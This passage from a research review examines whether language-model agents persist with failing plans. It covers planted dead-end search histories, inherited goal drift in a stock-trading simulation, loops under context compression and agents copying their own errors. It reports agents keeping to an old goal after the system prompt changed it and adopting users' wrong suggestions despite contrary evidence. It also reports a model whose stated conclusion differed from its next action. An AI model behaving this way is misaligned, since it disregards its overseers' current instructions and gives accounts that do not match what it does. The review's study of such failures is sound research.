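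Huang and colleagues reused the 30 sets of tests on three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They list sunk cost among the biases covered but report only the average shift across all 30 sets, which ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points depending on the model. Some of these biases push answers up and others push them down, so the average gives no information about escalation.

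They also tried instructing the models to think carefully and decide only on objective facts. This lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across the 30 biases. They list the five biases for which the instruction helped most, with gains of at least 4.5 points, and the five for which it hurt most, with losses of at least 11.6. Escalation is on neither list, so its change lay somewhere between a gain of 4.5 points and a loss of 11.6.

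### Famous experiments in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes Staw's paper, Arkes and Blumer's questions and many textbook accounts of both, so their answers to these scenarios may not show how biased they are. A model might repeat the answers that people gave, which would make it look more biased than it is. It might also recognise the experiment and act as a participant is supposed to act, or it might have learned the textbook lesson that sunk costs should be ignored, which would make it look less biased than it is.

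Barkett and colleagues' first study may have this problem because it reused Staw's divisions and sums of money, and in some trials even the years 1967 and 1972. o4-mini clearly wasn't repeating Staw's result, or it would have given the failing division about 65% of the money. It may still have recognised the case and given the answer a business-school teacher would want. Repeating the study with a new company, different sums and a less familiar kind of decision would make recognition less likely.

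Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed a set of experiments around this problem. Each has a textbook version and a version with invented content. In both versions, the prompt either names the psychological experiment or presents the task as routine work. Some prompts also describe the model as agreeable, or as sceptical and independent.

Bose's results for Solomon Asch's conformity experiment show the value of the design most clearly. In the original, several actors give the same wrong answer before a participant says which of three lines matches another line. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the textbook version as routine work, but it did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. In some answers, it gave the correct line and then switched to the group's answer. Naming the experiment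 may have led the model to act out the expected result, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate fell to 3.8%. The drop is consistent with the model recalling the experiment, although Llama was also worse at matching the symbols. A researcher who had tested only the textbook version, with the experiment named, could have reported that both models conform as people do.

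To test for sunk-cost bias, Bose described business projects, some of them invented, with or without a sentence about what the company had already spent. Bose estimates that such a sentence makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. For gpt-oss-120B, it made no difference in nine of twelve combinations of label, content and personality, and a difference of less than two points in the other three. The model didn't act out the bias even when the prompt named it. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro, which found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models it tested.

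This is better evidence than Barkett and colleagues' first study, because Bose varied the past spending directly. But the design would miss a weak bias, because the model is told that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. In the notation used earlier, *pv* − *c* is then far below *a*, and a small extra term *ks* for past spending would not change the choice. People do continue in similarly one-sided cases, such as the unfinished plane, so the model does differ from people. Detecting a weaker bias would require scenarios in which continuing and stopping are nearly equally good.

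Inventing the scenarios also only partly solves the problem that models may have seen similar questions in training. It stops a model from recognising the exact story, but a model that has learned the general lesson can apply it to any project described with a sentence about past spending. This is fine for users if the model also applies the lesson in situations that look nothing like a textbook question. The results also tell us little about the latest systems, because o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B date from 2025 and neither is close to the strongest models available in December 2026.

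### Stating a choice and acting on it

In all these scenarios, the past investment is only described in the prompt. The model hasn't done the work or spent anything, and its answer has no consequences for it. This could make human-like answers more common. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Qwen choices in which they could follow a human preference. When doing so required no sacrifice, 37.5% of the models' responses followed it, and the tendency weakened as the sacrifice grew. These experiments didn't concern sunk costs, but they suggest that models are most likely to imitate people when a choice is hypothetical and requires no sacrifice. That makes the absence of a sunk-cost effect in Bose's scenarios more striking.

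The investment scenarios leave out much of what could make an agent persist. They usually describe the project's prospects, so the model has little chance to persist because of its own mistaken diagnosis. They also contain no record of failed tool calls for the model to copy. At most, they can show whether a model treats a stated past cost as a reason to continue. The Django agent might pass all these tests and still rewrite the validation method a fourth time because it remains convinced that the fault is there.

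*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* uses a game in which the goals are fishing nets to fill with three kinds of sea animal. Players accept offers that affect the rest of the game instead of saying what they would do in a hypothetical case, so the game comes somewhat closer to measuring action.

Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with their goals about as long as people did, while the other models' persistence ranged from very low to very high. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched goals unusually often. This may be partly because it often failed to name an available option, so the researchers had to sample its answer again. Since even Centaur didn't match human persistence, there is little reason to expect a general-purpose model to do so just because its training text discusses the sunk-cost fallacy.

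Two models match people on this game while others don't, which is also a reason not to generalize about language models. The same caution applies to the scenario results, most of which come from a single model. Agents that act over many steps seem to behave less like the model in Bose's scenarios. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, eight of nine models changed strategy less often after a dead-end history than after a neutral one.

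## Experiments on agents with failed work behind them

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services put failed work into an agent's own history of tool calls, rather than describing it in a written scenario, and recorded what the agent did next. Their experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether work already done on a failing path keeps an agent on it.

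### Ten searches down the wrong path

A program generates a small fictional world for each question, so that a model can't answer from memory. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically under 20 words long. In one world, the agent has to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents link the curator to the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, the delegation to its leader Dagny Hollman, Hollman to an organisation she set up in Harrowgate in 1951, and that organisation to its name, Cobalt Laboratories. A separate chain links the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to a company called Meridian Analytics, but doesn't lead to the answer.

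The agent has a keyword search tool that returns up to three results and a tool that opens a document. It has to answer after 12 calls. Before it starts, Xiao and Yu insert 0, 2, 5 or 10 steps along the wrong chain into its context, written as its own tool calls with the results the search tool would really have returned. The inserted steps don't count towards the 12 calls, so an agent with ten of them has as many calls left as an agent with none, and a shortage of calls can't explain why it stays on the wrong chain.

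Xiao and Yu count a strategy switch if at least one of the agent's new searches returns mostly documents from the chain that leads to the answer. This is a generous standard because one such search is enough, even if the agent hasn't recognised that the first path has failed.

The neutral history, which controls for the length of the context, also contains ten searches, with the same number of results and a total length within 5% of the dead-end history, but they concern people and organisations that have nothing to do with either chain. The total loss of switching then splits into two parts:

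P(none) − P(dead end) = [P(none) − P(neutral)] + [P(neutral) − P(dead end)]

where each P is the share of worlds in which the agent switched after that history. The first bracket is the effect of having any long history at all, and the second is the effect of what the dead-end history contains.

Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switched in all 200 worlds with no history, in 87% after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end. Its switching rate therefore fell by 76.5 percentage points, 13 due to the longer context and 63.5 due to the dead-end content. The other models' rates fell much less.

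| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead end | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

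Eight of the nine differences are statistically significant, but most are small. Luna's 3.6 points come from seven worlds out of 197. Every model except Qwen reached the right chain in more than 80% of worlds, even after ten searches in the wrong place. A stronger model isn't always more flexible, since Anthropic's large Opus 5 lost more than twice as much as its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's Fable 5 is missing from the table because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool histories.

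Eight models switched every time after the neutral history, so the task was too easy to show whether a longer context has a small effect on them. A harder task might also have produced larger differences after the dead end.

### Why the dead end holds agents back

Bose found no sunk-cost effect in written scenarios, but told the model in those prompts that continuing had poor prospects. Xiao and Yu don't tell their agents that the committee leads nowhere, and it is a sensible place to look for a curator. The inserted steps are all searches, so the agent hasn't opened any document that might have ruled the path out. Its only evidence against the path is that ten searches haven't produced an answer. Some agents may therefore stay on the path because it still looks promising.

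Others may simply be following instructions. After the inserted searches, the user asks the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off". An agent that takes this literally will search for the committee again. The neutral history follows no particular line of inquiry, so the same request would give the agent much less direction.

The dead-end history also fills the context with names to search for, and Gumaan found that in small models the record of a failed call makes the same call more likely. Qwen's results fit an explanation based on content better than one based on effort, because its switching had already dropped sharply after two inserted steps. Two searches take little effort, but they are enough to add Ilsa Kalvane's name to the context.

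Sunk-cost weighting remains possible. Both histories contain ten wasted searches, but only the dead-end history gives the agent a path on which more searching might seem to make them worthwhile. To test for this, an experimenter could give two agents the same ten searches and tell one that each had taken a second and the other that each had taken an hour. Both would be told that a faster server now completes every search in a second. The agents would then have the same evidence, phrases to copy and time per future search, and would differ only in the time already spent.

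### Calling the work someone else's

Xiao and Yu also tested for a responsibility effect. They summarized the dead-end steps in one line each and changed only the description of who had done the work, presenting the steps either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant.

None of the ten models, which this time included Fable 5, showed a detectable difference in switching. For eight of them, the results rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. The largest estimated difference was 8 points, for Qwen, which switched less when the work was someone else's, the opposite of the human pattern. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.056, before any correction for testing ten models).

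This finding is evidence against self-justification as the reason agents persist, because an agent defending its own judgement should have found it easier to drop a stranger's path. It also fits the small and contradictory effects of responsibility in written scenarios, such as the one in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. It does not show whether agents give weight to past spending itself.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because the published confidence intervals suggest that Opus 5 and several other models switched in nearly every world under both descriptions. Opus 5 had switched in only 85% of worlds after seeing the full record of tool calls. If the summary produced almost no persistence, there was almost none for ownership to strengthen. Qwen's results varied more, so its test is more informative, and it showed no sign of persisting more when the work was described as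 its own. A better experiment would vary ownership using the full record, which does produce persistence, perhaps by presenting the tool calls as another agent's log.

### Planted and lived histories

The agents in these experiments hadn't chosen any of the searches attributed to them. This matters less for a model than for a person, because a model's only record of its past is the context. However, the worked example contains only tool calls and results. A real run often also includes the agent's reasons for each step, which may create more commitment than a list of searches does. A model might also never have pursued the failing approach for so long on its own.

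Xiao and Yu therefore tried an exploratory version in which the agent did the work itself. They rigged its first five searches to favour the wrong chain and did not alter any later ones, within the same budget of 12 calls. Many runs ended before a sixth search.

| Model | Runs that reached an unrigged search | Share of those that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.0% | 99.4% |
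| Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 12.5% | 96.0% |

Qwen rarely left a planted dead end, but it left one it had reached itself in 24 of the 25 runs that got far enough. Those runs may overstate how readily it switches, because they were the ones in which it kept searching, possibly because it was already looking for something new. The other 175 runs ended too early to tell whether it would switch. This version of the experiment also had no neutral comparison, so it can't show how much of the remaining persistence came from the failed work.

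### A wrong hypothesis from the user

Another experiment in the same paper concerns mistaken belief. The agent gets a question, such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and in one condition the user adds "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". Three documents support this wrong answer and three support the right one. The latter three are better sources because they are first-hand records from the time. The agent has eight calls to check the answer.

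The suggestion cut accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models that a dead-end history had affected least. It had no detectable effect on Opus 5, whose switching rate had fallen 15 points after the dead end. MiniMax M2.5, which the dead end hadn't affected at all, lost 21.5 points of accuracy. Mistaken belief and persistence after failed work therefore seem to be separate weaknesses.

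The search records show how the user's suggestion misled some of the models. It cut the share of runs in which Luna's searches found evidence for the right answer from 76% to 20.5%, because Luna mostly searched for the suggested name. MiniMax usually opened the opposing evidence, but in 45% of those runs it still adopted the user's answer. Telling MiniMax to search for other answers would therefore help little unless the instruction also changed how the model weighs the evidence it finds.

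Agents may accept a user's suggestion because they trust the user, which is different from sticking to their own view. When Xiao and Yu asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, no model became detectably less accurate, and GLM-5 improved by 9.5 points. This was a weak commitment because a model can only guess about a fictional world, whereas the Django agent had read the code and had reasons for its diagnosis.

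### Half-filled nets

In the fishing-net task, players can lose progress they have made themselves. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) designed the task for people in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. In each round, the player receives offers of different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and adds one of them to a net. The net holds only one kind of animal, so choosing a different kind empties it first. A full net scores a point, and the game ends after a fixed number of rounds.

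Suppose the net holds 33 and already has 15 crabs in it, and the offers are now 2 crabs or 9 fish a round. If the offers stayed the same, finishing with crab would take nine more rounds and starting again with fish would take four, so the player should throw the crabs away. If the crab offer were 6, three more rounds would fill the net, and the player should keep collecting crabs. The 15 crabs matter in both cases, but only because they reduce the number still needed.

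Real offers drift from round to round, and each has a 10% chance of a large jump up or down. Holton and colleagues therefore used a computer model that simulates many possible sequences of future offers and estimates which choice would fill a net soonest on average. For each round, the model calculates the value of abandoning the current goal, which is positive when switching is better. The researchers then fitted a curve showing how often each player abandoned the goal at each value. The player's indifference point is the value where the curve crosses 50%.

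The 30 healthy participants generally stayed with their current animal too long, and the bias grew as the net filled. Holton and colleagues explain this by attention. In a separate task between rounds, people remembered the position of their current animal's symbol better than the positions of the others, and people with a larger advantage tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.50). As the net filled, attractive alternatives lost influence on people's choices faster than a collapse in the current offer did. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC, an area low in the front of the brain) were less committed to their goals and did better at the game. Some human persistence may therefore come from not noticing alternatives, even if people give no weight to past effort.

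In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro and colleagues ran a text version of the task 40 times with each of five models.

| Player | Indifference point (0 is optimal) | Nets filled | Took the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
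| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

GPT-5 persisted significantly longer than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so it has no finite indifference point. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, switched too early. In this game, switching too early was much worse than staying too long. GPT-5 filled two fewer nets than people did, while Centaur filled little more than half as many as people. Centaur also chose worse replacements, so early switching explains only part of the gap.

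Agents with similar indifference points can also behave differently. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people but filled 4.5 fewer nets, partly because it picked worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but Holton and colleagues' data were public and may have been in its training data.

Sonnet's behaviour is hard to interpret as a reluctance to lose progress, because the model could have been copying its earlier choices. Its prompt listed every earlier round, which after a while included a long run of identical choices. The first round of each new net would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the player has nothing to lose when the net is empty. If Sonnet still took a poor crab offer then, sunk costs couldn't explain it.

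Molinaro and colleagues saw similar repetition from GPT-5.4 in their main task, where players choose which potion to make and guess its recipe. GPT-5.4 played through a web browser, as people did, and often chose the same potion and ingredients again whether or not the recipe had worked. Its median success rate while learning was zero. A failed recipe leaves nothing in the flask, so GPT-5.4 had no partial progress to protect.

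These results depend on the models' settings. Molinaro and colleagues set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning effort in their main study and used a similar set-up for the fishing game. GPT-5 might have switched more readily if it had reasoned for longer when comparing the remaining rounds.

### When a tool disappears

An agent can also keep following a failing plan because it can't find another. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this by disabling a tool mid-task. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 lookup functions, and an agent can answer each question in at least two ways that share no functions. When the agent tries the first useful function, the harness can return an error message that the function is unavailable and the agent should try another.

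| Model | Correct with all functions working | Correct after losing a function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Each model's accuracy fell by more than a third, although the error made it clear that the first plan had failed. Larger versions of Llama and Qwen answered more questions overall but were no better at recovering from an error.

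Sunk costs are a poor explanation here. The tool usually fails near the start, when the agent has little invested in it, and persisting can't make the function work. The agents' mistakes suggest a simpler explanation, which is that they often didn't find the function they needed. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, it never appeared in their search results, and in another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent didn't use it. When Wang and colleagues listed only the three relevant functions in the prompt, Qwen lost very little accuracy after an error, so it was able to abandon a broken plan when it could see a replacement.

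Agents should keep looking when a working alternative exists, but sometimes none does. In another test, Wang and colleagues supplied only functions that couldn't answer the question. Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually continued to the limit. On the solvable questions, successful runs were shorter than failed ones. This could be because harder questions take longer and agents fail them more often, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that extra turns don't help.

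These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Wang and colleagues did only preliminary work with reasoning models, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The experiment is still useful for interpreting persistence. Before blaming past effort for an agent's failure to switch, researchers should check whether the agent could find the alternative without any past effort.

### Keeping what a temporary goal left behind

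Sometimes an agent should drop a plan because the plan has succeeded. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, introduced a stock-trading simulation that tests whether agents do this. The agent runs a fund whose lasting goal is profit, but it is told to minimise emissions first, until it passes a set threshold. It then has to notice by itself that the temporary phase is over. Arike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure: continuing to buy low-emission stocks, and failing to sell the ones the agent already has.

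Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the simulation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. In one version, the weaker GPT-4o-mini completed the temporary phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over with the whole history in its context. If the fund has invested all its money, the drift score is the share in the wrong stocks, so a fund with 40% still in low-emission stocks scores 0.4.

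After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the score down to zero within its ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the current goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but left the old investments in place. After a 16-step phase, Gemini 2.5 Flash also recovered fully if it could reason before acting, and most models did somewhat better than after 32 steps.

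This behavior is closer to that of the Django agent, which moved to the right file but left its three useless edits in the old one, because changing what one does next is easier than undoing what one did before. It also resembles an investor who can't let go of a bad purchase, but it isn't a sunk-cost effect as economists use the term, since the fund can sell its stocks and the money in them isn't lost.

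Unclear instructions could produce the same behaviour, since an agent might interpret its "budget" as only new money. Menon and colleagues used a prompt that explicitly counted existing holdings as part of the budget, and most models still failed to sell. In a related test, however, the clearer wording eliminated the drift for GPT-5-mini, so some of the apparent persistence had come from the unclear wording.

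In the related test, the fund's goal was profit throughout, but stakeholders sent messages urging the agent to care about the environment. GPT-4o-mini gradually moved away from that goal over 30 steps, while every newer model kept to it when running the fund from the start. But when Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took over GPT-4o-mini's run, they followed its course because they inherited its transcript.

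Menon and colleagues suspected that a model's own history might be even harder to overcome. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. The models that didn't switch may not have noticed the new instruction. The experiment had no matching condition in which another model had done the first 15 steps, so it can't show whether it mattered that the models had done those steps themselves.

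The pattern was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients by priority. After the same kind of handover from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully from the temporary goal. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting patients is simpler than trading. Another possible reason is that an agent replaces its old decisions whenever it reorders the queue, whereas a stock stays in the fund until somebody sells it. Each trading experiment had ten runs and the emergency room had five, so small differences between models mean little.

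### Thirteen models on a plateau

Jajoo's *The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy* (2026) claims in its title to have found sunk-cost reasoning in agents. Jajoo put 13 models into a system that repeatedly writes and tests machine-learning code, with very high limits on the number of attempts, to see whether they would stop by themselves once their results no longer improved. Jajoo concludes that leading commercial models and general-purpose local ones wasted a lot of computing time by continuing unproductively, while newer models specialised in code recognised the plateau and stopped.

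The project's code page, m4vic's *AEOS*, includes the prompt. The agent has to write a function that sorts data into classes, and the harness reports its accuracy. The agent may output the single word STOP if it has "thoroughly explored multiple approaches" and expects no further improvement. The prompt also includes an instruction not to waste computing time on tiny gains.

Failing to stop under these conditions is a real fault, but the results can't show that agents continued because of what they had already spent, since Jajoo describes no comparison in which past investment varies while the prospects stay the same. The agents might have overestimated their chance of finding a better method, or kept writing code because they were following the rest of the prompt, which includes a rule to output only code. An agent could also take "thoroughly explored" seriously and try several more kinds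 of model before stopping.

The prompt also omits the price of computing time and the value of a more accurate model, so the agent can't calculate what another attempt is worth. Twenty more attempts might be reasonable if an improvement of one percentage point would save a hospital many wrong diagnoses, but even two might be too many if the data are an exercise. If the prompt included a price per attempt, researchers could calculate when the agent should stop and how far past that point it went.

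The number of attempts also doesn't show whether an agent is repeating a failed approach or looking for a new one. An agent that adjusts the same decision tree thirty times is persisting with a plan, while one that moves from trees to neural networks and then combines them is switching strategies, even if accuracy stays flat. The prompt for a later version of the system describes the sunk-cost fallacy as "repeating similar models with no improvement", which covers repetition whatever its cause.

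## Experiments on why agents repeat themselves

An agent can repeat a failed action for reasons other than commitment to its plan. The first attempt may no longer be in its context, or the agent may copy whatever appears most often there. It may choose the step that looks best now without considering what follows, or it may have learned to repeat itself in training. Researchers have tested most of these causes separately, in experiments where sunk costs could have had little or no effect.

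### Lost records

In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, and the tool returned the one at row 3, column 0. The search would keep returning that server until the agent marked it as visited, but the agent ran the same search two more times. It later marked the server, which ended the loop.

Chen and colleagues tested whether missing records cause an agent to repeat itself. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and its tasks came from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. They took 300 moments from 253 tasks, each just before the agent chose an action. They kept the latest completed call and its result in one version of the history and deleted both from the other. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record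 and 48.8% without it. They picked the moments before running the test, and the gap was still 44.3 points after they corrected for the mix of looping and loop-free runs.

An agent without the record of a call is in much the same position as one that never made it, so repeating the call is not unreasonable. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They took 150 moments when the agent had looped, rebuilt the context in several ways, and measured how often the model chose the repeated call.

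| What the context contained | Chose the call |
|---|---|
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same history, with a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% |
| The same history, with a note that also gave the result the call would return | 29.0% |
| The history up to just after the first call | 4.9% |
| The full history up to the moment of the loop | 16.5% |
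| The full history without the record of the first call | 53.3% |

Most of the drop comes from knowing the result. A note that only named the call made no difference, although a model that copies what it reads should have become more likely to choose it. The model could also partly distinguish pointless repeats from useful ones. At 80 other moments, when checking again made sense because an earlier call had returned something different, the model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples even with the full history.

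At another 150 looping moments, replacing the exact text of the call with a description did not make repeats rarer. The model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples when the context included the exact record, 17.6% when it included a one-line description instead, and 43.3% when it included neither. The rate was 18.9% when the context gave the result without saying that the agent had made the call, so identifying the work as the agent's own made little difference.

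### What compression removes

Context compression deletes many records at once. In Chen and colleagues' main set-up, the harness compresses the history once it exceeds 4,096 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarises everything in between. The share of runs with at least one loop rose from 29.0% with the full history to 57.3% with compression. The share was 51.0% with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 64.7% with a limit of 2,048. Many agents can hold a much longer history before compression starts, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

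Most of the extra loops repeated calls that the summary had replaced. In 32.1% of compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that it could no longer see word for word. In another 25.2%, it repeated a call that was still in its context, which is close to the 29.0% for agents with the full history. Memory loss therefore can't explain all the loops. Agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when their summaries listed past actions.

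Even a weak tendency to repeat can produce these remaining loops. Suppose an agent with its full history has a 3% chance at each step of repeating an earlier call. Over 12 steps, about the average length of these runs, it has a 31% chance of looping at least once.

The effect of compression also varies between models. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini models on the same tasks with and without compression. The loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 40.8% to 47.1% for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 3.1 8B looped in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with compression, so lost records explain little of its looping.

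Compression mainly increased exact repeats, which rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's actions. Near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%. Lost records are therefore a good explanation for an agent running the same search twice, but a poor one for the nearly identical patches that Liu and colleagues found in coding runs.

Loops also became more common as runs went on, even with the full history. They made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Later steps have more earlier calls to repeat, and the runs that last that long are probably harder, so the increase may not mean that commitment grows with investment.

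### Copying from the context

A language model learns to predict how a text continues. Since text is often repetitive, a phrase that has already appeared several times is likely to appear again. Continuing a pattern is useful when a user shows a model three translated sentences and wants a fourth in the same style. But an agent's history can also act as a set of examples. If eight of its last ten actions edited the validation method, a ninth edit is a likely continuation, whether or not the first eight worked.

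*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) calls agents' tendency to repeat themselves conversational inertia. Attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each piece of earlier text influences the next, was strongly focused on the models' own previous responses, in a pattern associated with imitation. That alone doesn't show that attention causes the copying. Better evidence comes from a comparison of identical situations, in which models imitated themselves more after a longer history than after a shorter one.

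In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a gambling task to isolate the effect of an action's frequency. The model tries to earn as much as possible by pressing ten buttons with different, unknown average payouts. They generated a random history of button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times, however badly that button paid. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time.

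Sunk costs probably don't explain the small model's choices. Pressing a button builds nothing that a later press could save, and the model had no reason of its own for the earlier presses. The difference between the two versions suggests that simple copying is mainly a fault of small models. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that Gumaan's evidence of copying also comes from small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Schmied and colleagues tested only the Gemma 2 family, from 2024, so their percentages don't measure the bias's strength in current models.

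### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can also develop a tendency to make mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn.

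A model that was 99% accurate on each turn would have a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on, either because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own errors.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history and chose what share of the earlier answers was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history.

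The models had no plan to defend, and the correct total kept changing, so they weren't just repeating one wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues think a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a more likely continuation. If this applies to coding, three bad patches in the context could make the fourth worse even after the agent has moved to the right file.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards had shifted these models toward producing correct answers instead of likely text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. An agent debugging a program can't ignore its earlier attempts, because it has to keep track of which fixes have failed. Newer models still sometimes repeat themselves, as the loops in Gemini 3.1 Pro show.

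Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated how many resembled this effect. The estimates were about 20% on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text). These figures are rough upper limits at best, because they include runs in which an agent misjudged its progress or blamed the wrong cause, and a mistaken belief could produce the same record as this effect.

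Removing old text can reduce one cause of repetition and worsen another. Sinha and colleagues found that a model kept the running total correctly for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, since the task no longer required the older ones. But when Chen and colleagues cut old history in CodeGym, 65.3% of runs looped, more than twice the rate with the full history.

An agent's mistakes can also outlast the text that records them. If a harness deletes the record of the Django agent's three useless edits, the edits are still in the file, but in Sinha and colleagues' task the errors existed only in the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* varies the record and the state of the world separately, and finds that removing errors from the record hurts when they remain in the world. It also cites an experiment in which small code models repaired failed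 programs as well after a notice with no content as after real error output. Those models apparently made little use of the information in the error output, which would also make it hard for them to learn that a plan had failed.

### Choosing the step that looks best now

The larger Gemma 2 model mostly avoided the frequency bias but explored too little. With ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried an average of only 6.5 buttons and then kept to the best one it had found. With 20 buttons, it tried fewer than half. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness. It differs from escalation because the chosen button may be giving fairly good rewards, but it can make an agent keep its first workable plan for too long without learning what the alternatives would have given.

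Schmied and colleagues also asked the model to apply a standard rule that favours buttons with high payouts but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In its written calculations, the model identified the right button 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, it pressed the best button it had already tried more often (58%) than the one it had just identified (21%). An agent's written conclusion is therefore not reliable evidence of what it will do next, and it could write that its diagnosis looks wrong and then edit the same method again.

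The model could use information about the alternatives once it had some. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button first, its results came close to those of the standard rule. Similarly, in *Hell or High Water*, an agent handled a broken tool much better if the prompt listed the replacements.

Greedy choices, which take whatever step looks best at the moment, can do more damage when early steps limit later options. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts that always contained a path to the answer. Some first steps were traps that looked best on their own but led to a worse part of the network. An agent that scored one step at a time often chose the traps and rarely recovered from an early error. An agent that simulated a few steps ahead before each choice avoided more traps and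 recovered more often.

When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first step, the strategies performed equally well, but all of them failed after a forced step into a trap, including the one that looked ahead. This suggests part of the lock-in came from the task, where a wrong step could be impossible to repair. The Django agent, by contrast, can undo its edits at any time. A greedy first choice may explain why it opened the wrong file, but it doesn't explain why the agent was still there thirty steps later.

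### Habits from training

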